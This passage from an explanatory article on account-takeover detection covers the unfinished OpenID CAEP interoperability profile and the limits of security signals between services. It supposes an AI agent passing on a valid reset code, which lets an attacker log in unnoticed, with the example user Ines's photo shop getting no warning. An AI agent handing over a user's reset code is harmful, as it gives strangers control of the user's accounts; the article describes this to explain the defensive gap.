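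A further specification, meant to help different companies' CAEP software work together, isn't finished either. It went out for final review in July 2026, but in September the working group decided that it needed changes and a new review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

Signals also depend on somebody noticing the takeover. If an agent passes on a valid reset code, the login that follows may look normal, so no service would have anything to report. Even when Google notices a takeover, it warns only apps connected to the account. Ines logs in to the photo shop with an email address and a password, so the shop would receive no warning that someone else had been reading her mail.
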